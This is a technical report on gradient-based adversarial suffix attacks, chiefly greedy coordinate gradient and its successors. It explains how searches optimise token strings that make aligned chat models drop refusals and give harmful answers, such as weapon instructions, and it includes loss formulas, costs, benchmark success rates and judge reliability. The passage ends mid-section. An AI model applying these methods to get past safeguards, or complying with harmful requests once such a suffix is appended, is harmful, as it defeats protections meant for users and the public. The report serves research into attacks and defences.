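# Gradient-based adversarial suffix attacks on aligned language models, and what they can be optimised to do

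## What is an adversarial suffix?

An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens (words or word fragments) that a computer search has optimised to change a language model's response when added to the end of a prompt. Researchers built the best-known suffixes to get past the safety training of chat models, and most work on suffixes still has that aim. The same kind of search can be used for other aims, and a suffix may change more about the model's answers than its makers intended.

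In a typical case, a user asks a chat model for instructions for making a weapon, and the model refuses. The user then sends the same request followed by about twenty tokens of word fragments, stray punctuation and part of an instruction about sentence order. This time the model begins by agreeing and restating the request ("Sure, here is..."), then gives the instructions it had just withheld. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, produced such suffixes automatically with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to propose single-token swaps and then tests them. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, their attack succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful requests.

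### Tokens, probabilities and activations

A model's tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which in Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, has 32,000 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities for the next token:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, then adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. One can therefore compute the probability of a particular answer without having the model generate it, and most suffix searches optimise a quantity of this sort.

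Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by a table of learned numbers to get the token's embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then transforms the embeddings, mixing in information from earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and the activation at the last layer and last position determines the logits.

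A chat application wraps the user's text in a chat template before passing it to the model. The template usually consists of a system prompt with general instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, and a marker that opens the model's turn. The attacker controls only the user's text. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) stressed in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this makes an attack much harder, because fixed tokens always stand between the attacker's last token and the model's first. The position of the attacker's tokens also matters a lot. Against a LLaMA model with chat training but no safety training, one of the attacks they tried produced toxic text in 61% of trials when its tokens came after the question, and in 2% when they came before it.

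Text is harder to attack than images because tokens are discrete, while pixel values can be changed by small amounts. With an image, an attacker can compute the gradient (the direction in which small changes most increase some loss), move every pixel slightly the opposite way, and repeat. There is no token one hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker can still treat a token's one-hot vector as continuous and take a gradient through it, but the gradient describes an infinitesimal step and may be a bad estimate of the effect of swapping one token for another. Optimising free vectors in place of real embeddings makes small steps possible again, and Zou and colleagues found such attacks easy to construct. However, the resulting vectors generally correspond to no tokens, so nobody can type them into a chat window. With real tokens, the search is slow and the space is enormous (twenty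 positions with 32,000 choices each give about 10^90 strings). *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimates that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision.

### How models learn to refuse, and who can read their weights

A model trained only on internet text continues text, sometimes in ways its developers don't want, so they train it further. Instruction tuning uses examples of tasks phrased as instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Related methods learn from preference pairs directly or replace the human raters with an AI system. When the training data include harmful requests, the model learns to treat some requests as harmful and refuse them, typically with an apology and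 a statement that it cannot help.

This training makes the harmful answer improbable but does not necessarily remove the model's ability to produce it. Zou and colleagues cite a conjecture by Wolf and colleagues that if training weakens an unwanted behaviour without eliminating it, some prompt will still bring it back. They consider their own results consistent with this conjecture.

Using gradients to find such a prompt requires white-box access, which means being able to read the model's weights and compute gradients through it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, as do the developers of a closed model and any red teams (groups that attack a system to find its faults) they grant it to. Ordinary users of a closed model do not have it.

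Jain and colleagues point out that someone who holds a model's weights could fine-tune the safety training away and would not need a suffix. Suffixes still have two uses. A suffix found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one, whereas fine-tuning the open model has no effect on the closed one. A developer can also search for the worst possible input to learn things about a model that ordinary test questions do not reveal. Carlini and colleagues had this second use in mind. They wanted to know whether any input would produce the bad output, and were not considering a particular attacker.

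### From HotFlip to 2023

The gradient trick goes back at least to Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character. Let J be the classifier's loss and x the one-hot vector for one character. Their estimate of the effect of replacing character a with character b is a difference of two partial derivatives:

change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

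A single backward pass through the network gives these numbers for every possible replacement at every position, whereas a naive attacker would have to run the classifier once per replacement. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

HotFlip tailored its changes to one text at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, averaged the loss over batches of examples to find a single string that would work on any input. Placing "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They used the same algorithm, changing only the loss function, to misdirect question-answering systems and to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, produce racist text.

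Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the search to find added tokens that would reveal what a model had learned in pretraining. Unlike the earlier search, theirs used the gradient only to shortlist candidate tokens. They then ran a forward pass for each candidate to measure its actual effect, and kept the best one. With the resulting prompts, RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% with a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand. The best template contained the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", so unreadable strings are not unique to attacks.

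The methods of early 2023 mostly failed against aligned chat models. Carlini and colleagues tried two of them, ARCA and GBDA, allowing each to modify up to thirty tokens and aiming for only one to three tokens of toxic output. When the added tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded against Vicuna in 8% of trials and GBDA in 1%. To test whether the failures were due to robust models or weak attacks, they used brute force on GPT-2 to build test cases known to have a solution. ARCA solved only 11.1% of these, and 30.6% with ten times as many tokens, so the attacks were too weak to show whether a model was robust. Adversarial images succeeded in every trial against models that accept both pictures and text, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would succeed too.

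GCG appeared the following month, with Carlini and Nasr among its authors. It differs little from AutoPrompt, and Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had managed it sooner. They guessed that earlier researchers mainly wanted to fool text classifiers, where an attack counts only if the altered text still means the same to a human reader. That requirement ruled out junk text, but a chat model that gives weapon instructions after a string of junk has still failed.

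### How researchers count a success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of test prompts on which the attack counts as successful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(answer_i, behaviour)

where N is the number of test prompts, and c, the judge, returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour in question and 0 if it does not. Some researchers sample several answers to each prompt and count a success if any one of them is harmful. This report writes that rate as ASR@n, for n answers. It can only equal or exceed the rate for a single one of those answers, so the two are not comparable. Zou and colleagues, for instance, checked eight answers per prompt for Google's PaLM-2 and one for the GPT models.

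Two sets of test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, recur throughout the literature. Zou and colleagues made AdvBench, which has 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 textual and 110 involving images, and reserves 410 of them for testing. It was partly a response to weaknesses in earlier sets; one HarmBench author sampled twenty AdvBench behaviours and found that a Google search answered half of them. Both sets remain in use. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) uses AdvBench prompts, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) includes HarmBench as a standardised benchmark.

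The weak point of the attack success rate (ASR) is the judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded. The simplest kind of judge is a list of refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses one as its primary metric. It counts an answer as a successful attack if the answer contains none of thirty phrases, has at least ten characters and does not begin with an error or blocking message. Such a rule checks only that the model did not refuse, not that it provided what the user asked for. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement to persuade children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents to keep detergent away from their children. The rule scored this as a success because the answer contained no listed phrase. A suffix that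 only made a model give irrelevant answers would likewise achieve an ASR of 100%.

Phrase lists also err in the other direction, counting a reply as a refusal when the model apologises and then complies. Their results depend on how much text the model writes before the experimenter stops it. Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change ASR by up to 30%, and that earlier papers had not standardised it. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained a model, based on Llama 2 13B, to judge all but the copyright cases. They count an attack as successful if the answer attempts the behaviour. A malicious program full of bugs still counts, because the benchmark measures willingness, and a stricter test would give incompetent models better safety scores.

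Model judges disagree with one another, even though they assess what an answer means. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared a dedicated safety classifier with three general chat models used as judges. The classifier caught nearly all harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The chat models raised fewer false alarms per harmful answer caught in most cases, but they missed 35% to 94% of the harmful answers. Gao also ran GCG against the classifier and reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts. When Davis and colleagues changed the judge model but kept the judging instructions the same, the reported ASR of one GCG successor ranged from 6% to 88%.

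Judges do sometimes agree. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7B gave closely matching attack success rates (ASRs) when they judged answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both judges could still be wrong. The safest reading is that ASRs can be used to compare attacks scored by the same judge at the same answer length, and that differences between papers mean little unless they are very large.

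### Search, objective and effect

It helps to distinguish the search method, the objective and the effect, which the phrase "jailbreak suffix" conflates. The search method is the procedure that proposes and selects tokens, such as GCG. The objective is the quantity that the search minimises or maximises. In the original attack, this was the target-string loss, the negative log-probability of a chosen output text such as "Sure, here is". The effect is how the finished suffix changes the model's answers.

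Suppose someone uses GCG to make a model begin its answers with "Ahoy". The objective covers only that word, so the model might write it and then answer normally. If it kept talking like a sailor to the end, its style would have changed. Style is the form of an answer, such as verse, numbered points or tone, apart from its values or accuracy. If the model also began to defend smuggling when asked about taxes and scorn people who work on land when asked about careers, its persona would have changed. A persona is a consistent character that shows across unrelated questions in values, attitudes and manner. Refusal is separate from both, since it concerns whether the model answers the request at all.

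A suffix can also meet the optimisation objective without having the intended effect. Zou and colleagues point out that a search rewarded only for the first word "Sure" might find a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke". The model would then say "Sure" without giving the harmful answer.

Attack success rate (ASR) measures only whether the model complied. A suffix could turn every answer into rhyming couplets or give the model new political opinions without changing the ASR. Detecting a change of style requires a judge that scores form, and detecting a change of persona requires questions unrelated to the request the suffix was optimised for.

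## How does greedy coordinate gradient find a suffix?

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with a meaningless suffix, by default twenty exclamation marks, and changes one token at a time to lower the target-string loss. This loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its answer with text the attacker chose.

### The loss

Call the chosen text the target and write its tokens as y_1, …, y_m. The model reads three things before it answers: x, which is everything before the suffix (the system prompt and the user's request); s, the suffix itself; and c, the template tokens that come after the suffix and open the model's turn. The target-string loss is

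L(s) = −log p(y_1, …, y_m | x, s, c) = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, s, c, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here p(A | B) is the probability the model assigns to text A given text B, log is the natural logarithm, and t runs from 1 to m. The two forms are equal because the logarithm turns the product of the tokens' probabilities into a sum. Only s changes during the search.

Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and an experimenter wants the answer to begin "Ahoy, here is a recipe for pancakes". This opening is the target. Zou and colleagues used "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, because they expected a model that began this way to go on to comply. Later researchers found better targets, but the search works the same way for any target.

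A loss of 0 would mean that the model is certain to write the target, and a loss of 3.0 means that the target has a probability of e^−3.0, or about 5%. When the loss is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the target has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens must then also have a probability above one half, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write the full target. At higher losses, it may or may not do so.

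To compute the loss, the software appends the target to the input and runs the model once (a forward pass). One pass gives the probabilities of all m target tokens because the model computes a next-token distribution at every position.

The sum gives every target token the same weight, although some are much harder to obtain than others. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss separately for the first, second, fourth and eighth target tokens during GCG runs, and concluded that most of the difficulty lies in the first. This makes sense because each later token is scored as if the model had already written the ones before it. After "Sure, here is", the model has few natural ways to continue, but "Sure" has to replace the start of a refusal.

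### One step of the search

With unlimited computation, one could try every vocabulary token at every suffix position and keep the best single swap. GCG approximates this search in five stages.

1. **Compute the gradient.** The software runs the model forwards and then backwards to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position.
2. **Make the shortlists.** At each position, it takes the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries, meaning those that the gradient predicts would lower the loss most.
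3. **Draw a batch.** It makes B copies of the suffix. In each copy it picks one position at random and replaces the token there with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. **Test the batch.** It computes the true loss of each copy with a forward pass.
5. **Keep the best copy.** The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, and the next step starts from there.

The first stage works because a token's embedding is its one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, and multiplication, unlike looking up a row in the table, has a gradient. If g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i, and E_v is the embedding of token v, then the entry for putting v at position i is the dot product

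G(i, v) = g_i · E_v

One backward pass gives g_i for every position, and multiplying each g_i by the embedding table gives G for every token at that position. With twenty positions and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is 640,000 values.

In greedy coordinate gradient, a "coordinate" is one position in the suffix. The search is "greedy" because it takes the best swap it finds at each step without considering what that swap will make possible later. In the published pseudocode, the best candidate in each batch replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher. As *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the loss can therefore rise from one step to the next. An occasional increase may help the search escape a local minimum.

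### Why the gradient proposes and the forward pass decides

For a swap from the current token u to a new token v at position i, the gradient gives the same kind of estimate as in HotFlip, written here with embeddings:

L(after the swap) ≈ L(before the swap) + g_i · (E_v − E_u)

This treats the loss as a straight line between the two embeddings. The true loss curves, so the estimate generally gets less reliable as the distance between E_u and E_v grows. (The shortlist can ignore E_u, because g_i · E_u is the same for every candidate at that position and does not affect their order.)

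In the pancake example, with made-up numbers, the current suffix has a loss of 3.0 and the batch contains two swaps, A and B.

| Suffix | Loss predicted from the gradient | Loss measured by a forward pass | Probability of the "Ahoy" target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | – | 3.0 | 5% |
| With swap A | 1.8 | 2.7 | 7% |
| With swap B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 12% |

A search that relied on the gradient alone would choose A and lower the loss by 0.3. GCG measures the loss for both swaps, finds that B lowers it by 0.9, and keeps B. It then computes a new gradient from the suffix containing B. The estimated benefit of swap A may rise or fall, since the effect of one token depends on the others.

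The estimates can be this bad in practice. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of shortlisted tokens with their ranking by true effect on the loss. Over 640 samples, the agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The comparison covered only shortlisted tokens, so the gradient could still be good at separating a few hundred promising tokens from the other 31,000 or so, even if it can't put the promising ones in order.

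Experiments with a harmless objective support this reading. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searched for text that would strongly activate chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The researchers replayed earlier GCG runs and generated new candidate swaps at each point. Among swaps drawn from the gradient's shortlist, those ranked near the top improved the result barely more often than those ranked near the bottom, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When the researchers instead drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens the gradient ranked highly. The gradient also missed many good swaps, and the good tokens it ranked lowest were mostly punctuation and formatting.

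*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that, on Llama 3 8B, GCG did consistently worse when it proposed swaps at random than when it used a gradient. So the gradient is worth computing, even though it poorly predicts the effect of any particular swap.

The dot product is one source of error because it grows with the length of the move from one embedding to another, as well as with how closely the move follows the direction in which the loss falls. *TAO-Attack* (2026) argues that GCG therefore favours some tokens that are far away and poorly aligned with that direction. Swap A could involve such a token. Several faster variants of GCG change the ranking for this reason.

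GCG can use an estimated gradient because it chooses the final swap using forward passes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version that skips the backward pass and uses a separately trained predictor to estimate the gradient from the model's activations, leaving the rest of GCG unchanged. A less accurate gradient produces a worse shortlist, but the search still measures the true loss of every candidate swap before accepting one.

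The search can get stuck even when it measures the loss accurately. Every step depends on random draws, and a greedy search can reach a suffix that no single swap in its batch improves much. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, and the gap between the best and worst run was typically about 20% of the strongest activation that the target feature showed on ordinary text. Starting from text the model had written worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. A failed run is therefore only weak evidence that no working suffix exists.

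### What a search costs

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, shortlists of k = 256, a batch of B = 512 and 500 steps. With Llama 2's vocabulary, the numbers for a single step are:

| | Number of swaps | Share of all single swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible single swap (20 × 31,999) | 639,980 | 100% |
| On the shortlists (20 × 256) | 5,120 | 0.8% |
| Tested with a forward pass | 512 | 0.08% |

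Over 500 steps, this comes to 256,000 forward passes to test candidates, plus 500 forward and backward passes for the gradients. Testing every possible swap at every step would take about 320 million forward passes, or 1,250 times as many. The gradients use only a tiny share of the compute, so making GCG more efficient requires testing fewer candidates or using less compute to test each one.

Jain and colleagues put the budget of the original attack at 513,000 model evaluations over two models. That equals 2 models × 500 steps × 513 evaluations, which suggests that they counted 512 candidates and one gradient for each model at each step.

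A search takes a moderate amount of time. Li and colleagues report 49 minutes for one full-size search against Llama 2 7B. With a batch of 64 instead of 512, the search took 7 minutes and reached an average loss of 0.350, compared with 0.247 for the larger batch. The average harmfulness of the resulting answers, as scored by two judge models, fell from 65.5% to 58.2%. Since the smaller batch tests only an eighth as many suffixes, many of the tests in the original configuration add little. About 6% of the suffixes that GCG tested were repeats from earlier in the same run.

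### The difference from AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt, the earlier method by Shin and colleagues, chooses one position and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads its batch of tests over the whole suffix. With 512 tests and twenty positions, GCG tries about 26 replacements at each position, while AutoPrompt tries all 512 at one.

Zou and colleagues describe this change as seemingly minor but report that it had a surprisingly large effect. They ran GCG and AutoPrompt with the same batch size, k and number of steps, and tested whether each could make a model write an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B, and AutoPrompt on 25%. With Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on 3%.

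This is probably because positions differ in how much a new token can improve the suffix. If the token at position 7 is already about as good as any other, AutoPrompt can use a whole step testing replacements there without improving the suffix, while GCG will usually find a better token at another position. GCG also loses little by testing fewer tokens per position, because a token's rank within the shortlist says so little about how well it will work that 26 random picks are a reasonable sample of the 256.

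The comparison may have been slightly unfair to AutoPrompt. With k = 256, each position has only 256 shortlisted tokens, so if Zou and colleagues applied their stated settings literally, at least half of AutoPrompt's 512 tests at each step were repeats. The repeats could account for part of the gap, but they probably can't explain a difference between 3% and 57%, because Li and colleagues lost little by cutting GCG's batch to an eighth.

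### Suffixes that do not survive being typed

GCG edits a list of token numbers, but a user of a chat service sends text, which the service's tokeniser splits into tokens. Different lists of tokens can spell the same text, and the tokeniser will produce only one of them. Suppose the search settles on a suffix in which the token "pan" comes directly before the token "cake". If the vocabulary also has a single token for "pancake", the tokeniser may well produce that one instead. The model then receives an untested suffix, one token shorter than the original, and the attack may stop working.

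The usual remedy is to convert each candidate to text and back to tokens before testing it, and to discard it if the tokens have changed, because nobody could produce the original tokens by typing. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for research on attacks, reports results for 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. The filter in nanoGCG, a widely used implementation, rejected 54.7% of them.

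Even that filter lets some bad candidates through, because it checks the suffix on its own. The suffix's first token can merge with the end of the user's request, and its last can merge with the template tokens that follow. *AdversariaLLM* converts the whole conversation to text and back to tokens, which raised the share of rejected candidates to 56.4%. The change affected 94% of runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were impossible to type.

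The stricter check and other corrections, such as fixing misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn tokens, together raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, test prompts and attack algorithm. The check alone may have contributed much less. Two papers can therefore report noticeably different results for "GCG" on the same model because their software handles text differently.

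### One suffix for many prompts

The procedure so far produces a suffix for one request. To get a universal suffix, one that works on many different prompts, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over a set of training prompts:

L_total(s) = Σ_j L_j(s)

where L_j is the target-string loss for prompt j. Each prompt has its own target, because the target repeats the request. The suffix s is the same for all of them.

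The steps are otherwise the same as before. The software computes a gradient for each prompt, limits each gradient's length to one and adds them together to make the shortlists. The limit presumably stops one prompt with a very steep gradient from having too much influence on the choice. The software then tests each candidate swap on every prompt and keeps the one with the lowest total loss. AutoPrompt instead shortlists tokens using one batch of examples and scores them on another.

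The search starts with the first prompt and adds the next one only when the suffix works on all the prompts added so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for every prompt at once. It also saves computation, because each candidate needs one forward pass per prompt. A single step takes 512 forward passes with one prompt and 12,800 with all 25 of their training prompts.

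Gradients can also be added across models that share a tokeniser, even if their embeddings have different lengths, because each gradient has one entry per token in the vocabulary. Zou and colleagues combined gradients from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna to find suffixes that would also work on closed models. In one run, they also included two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. An embedding suffix, which is made of free vectors instead of real tokens, cannot be shared between models in this way.

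### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, in three ways. In the first, the model had to write an exact harmful string, averaging 16 tokens, and the optimised tokens made up the user's whole message. In the second, they optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests. In the third, they optimised one universal suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with two methods, GBDA and PEZ, that optimise a continuous stand-in for the tokens.

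| Model and method | Exact strings | One suffix per request | Universal suffix, 25 training requests | Universal suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B, PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B, GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
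| Llama 2 7B, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B, GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

On Vicuna, AutoPrompt was nearly as good as GCG at getting harmful requests answered, so Vicuna's safety training was evidently easy to bypass even with a method from 2020. GCG did better on the harder tasks of making a model output an exact string and attacking Llama 2.

Surprisingly, a single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of new ones with Llama 2, while a suffix optimised for one particular request worked only 56% of the time. Perhaps a search on one request can lower the loss by making the opening phrase likely without making the model comply, while a suffix that has to work for 25 requests must do something more general. The search on 25 requests also used far more computation, and its success rate comes from a single suffix, so luck may have played a part.

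Later measurements of the same algorithm are lower for Llama 2. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports results for the standard configuration on 200 HarmBench prompts, scored by HarmBench's own judge. With one suffix per request, the ASR was 86% for Vicuna 1.5 7B, 63% for Gemma 1.1 7B, 35% for Llama 3 8B and 32% for Llama 2 7B. For the universal version, Liu and colleagues report 19.5% for Llama 2 on HarmBench test prompts, compared with the 84% Zou and colleagues reported on AdvBench. The prompts and the judges both changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. Like the original study, the later ones found Llama 2 much harder to attack than most open models of its generation.

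The original algorithm still works on newer small models. In a revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues ran plain GCG with the reduced batch size of 64 on five open models released between July 2023 and February 2026. The average harmfulness scores were 58.2% for Llama 2 7B, 47.7% for Qwen3-4B, 64.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 80.6% for Gemma 3 4B and 77.9% for Qwen3.5-4B. These scores favour the attacker because they use the best result from the ten lowest-loss suffixes for each request. But all five models were scored the same way, and Qwen3.5-4B, the newest, resisted the attack less well than Llama 2 7B, the oldest.

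## Which later search methods do better, and by how much?

Several later search methods reach a lower target-string loss than GCG with the same computation, but the improvement is moderate, and tuning GCG's settings achieves much of it. The lowest average losses so far come from algorithms that AI agents assembled from earlier methods, but these did no better than plain GCG against Llama 2. Fair comparisons are rare because many papers change the target phrase, the prompt or the final selection along with the search method.

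### Choosing better swaps

GCG discards its gradient after every step. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024) proposes keeping a running average of recent gradients, a technique known as momentum. The method, MAC, replaces the gradient g_t at step t with

m_t = μ m_{t−1} + (1 − μ) g_t

where μ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the past. MAC builds its shortlists from m_t and otherwise works like GCG.

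Suppose that μ is 0.5 and that the average starts at the first gradient. Over two steps, the gradient entry for token A goes from −0.2 to −1.2, while the entry for token B goes from −0.7 to −0.8. GCG would now rank A first. The running averages are −0.70 for A and −0.75 for B, so MAC ranks B first. Since a single gradient predicts the effect of a swap so poorly, a token that ranks well at several steps in a row is probably a safer choice.

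GCG also makes little use of its test results, since it measures the loss of 512 swaps and uses only one. I-GCG, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2024, sorts the tested swaps by loss and combines the best two in one suffix, the best three in another, and so on. It then measures the loss of each combination and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The extra test is needed because two swaps that each lower the loss on their own may not lower it together. The full method also changes the target phrase and the starting suffix, so its published success rates do not isolate the benefit of making several swaps at once.

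Faster-GCG, by Li and colleagues, penalises tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's. It also records the suffixes it has tested to avoid retesting them.

### Testing swaps more cheaply

All three methods still use most of their computation to test candidates. Predicting the gradient instead of computing it, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* does, therefore can't save much computation at GCG's usual batch size.

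*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) reduces the cost of the tests instead. Its method uses a small "draft" model to filter the candidates:

1. The search produces a batch of candidate suffixes in the same way as GCG.
2. The draft model computes the target-string loss of every candidate.
3. The full model computes the loss of a small random sample of them, the probe set.
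4. The software compares the two models' rankings of the probe set. The more closely they agree, the fewer of the draft model's top candidates it keeps.
5. The full model tests the remaining candidates, and the best suffix it has measured goes forward to the next step.

If the full model has 7 billion parameters and the draft model has 0.5 billion, running the draft model on 512 candidates takes about as much compute as 37 passes through the full model. Running the full model on a probe set of 32 candidates and on the 64 left after filtering brings the step to the equivalent of 133 full passes, instead of 512. This reduction depends on finding a small model whose losses resemble those of the full model.

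*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) applies a similar filter to save queries to the target model. The attack samples many neighbours of the current suffix, ranks them with a loss computed locally, and evaluates only the best ones on the target. It also keeps a list of the best suffixes it has not yet explored, so it can return to an earlier one if the search stops improving.

### Searching over mixtures of tokens

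Other methods let each position in the suffix hold a mixture of tokens instead of swapping one token at a time. A position might be 50% "ship", 30% "boat" and 20% "cake", and the model receives the weighted average of the three embeddings. Mixtures can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent can update all positions at once. But the search must replace each mixture with a single token at the end, and the resulting suffix may have a high loss even if the mixtures had a low one.

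Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, update the weight X(i, v) of token v at position i as follows:

new X(i, v) = X(i, v) · exp(−η · ∂L/∂X(i, v)) / Z_i

Here η sets the step size, and dividing by Z_i makes the weights at position i add up to one. In the example, if η is 0.5 and the gradients are 0 for "ship", −2 for "boat" and 2 for "cake", the three weights are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 0.37. After rescaling, the mixture is 36% "ship", 59% "boat" and 5% "cake".

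Biswas and colleagues sharpen the mixtures by adding a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position. The penalty is 0.53 when the largest weight is 59% and 0.01 when it is 99%. Its strength grows a hundredfold during the search, which lets the mixtures spread out early and pushes them towards a single token later. After every update, the software takes the token with the largest weight at each position, measures the true loss of the resulting suffix, and keeps the best suffix so far.

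Projected gradient descent (PGD), an earlier method of the same kind, subtracts the gradient from the weights instead of multiplying. This can produce negative weights or weights that do not sum to one, so PGD has to make each mixture valid again after every step.

Biswas and colleagues compared the methods on 200 harmful requests per model and counted an attack as successful only if two judge models agreed. Under the looser of their two thresholds, exponentiated gradient descent succeeded on 20.5% of requests with Llama 2, GCG on 13.5% and PGD on 8.5%. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 60%, 49.5% and 46%. On two of the other three models, exponentiated gradient descent led GCG by three percentage points or less. The researchers wrote their own implementation of PGD because they had no public code for it.

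All methods ran for the same number of steps, which gave GCG a large advantage in computation. Each GCG step tests 512 candidate suffixes, while a step of exponentiated gradient descent needs only one backward pass and a couple of forward passes. Matching GCG's success rate in the same number of steps therefore means matching it with much less computation.

### Proposing tokens with a diffusion model

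*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) searches with a diffusion language model instead of the target model's gradient. A diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text from the words on both sides. The search starts with 80 masked tokens and writes the whole prompt, not just a suffix.

At each step, the software picks 20 of the 80 positions at random. For each position, it takes the 32 tokens to which the diffusion model assigns the highest probability, then draws 64 candidates from this pool. Because the target model cannot read masks, the diffusion model fills in any that remain before the target model computes the loss. The software then keeps the new token from the best candidate and discards the temporary tokens. The resulting text is fairly readable, which helps it pass filters that reject gibberish.

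Turbal and colleagues tested the method on 48 harmful requests with HarmBench's judge. They gave every attack at most one hour per request.

| Target model | No attack | GCG | Diffusion-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.2% | 68.8% | 97.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.1% | 77.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 4.2% | 70.8% |

These gaps exaggerate the difference between the searches. The researchers compressed the models' weights to four bits, and without that compression GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B rises from 0% to 25%. Their own method also has a selection stage that GCG lacked. It keeps searching after its first success, uses one judge model to help collect at least eight promising prompts, and uses another to pick the best.

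The losses on Llama 3 8B are a better guide to the search itself. The lowest loss in each run averaged 0.073 for the diffusion-guided search and 0.288 for GCG. The two searches still used different prompt lengths and slightly different targets, but the gap suggests that likely words can be better proposals than tokens the gradient favours. Measuring the loss remained essential. When the software picked among the proposals at random, the lowest loss averaged 2.276 and the model never wrote the full target.

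### Before or after the request

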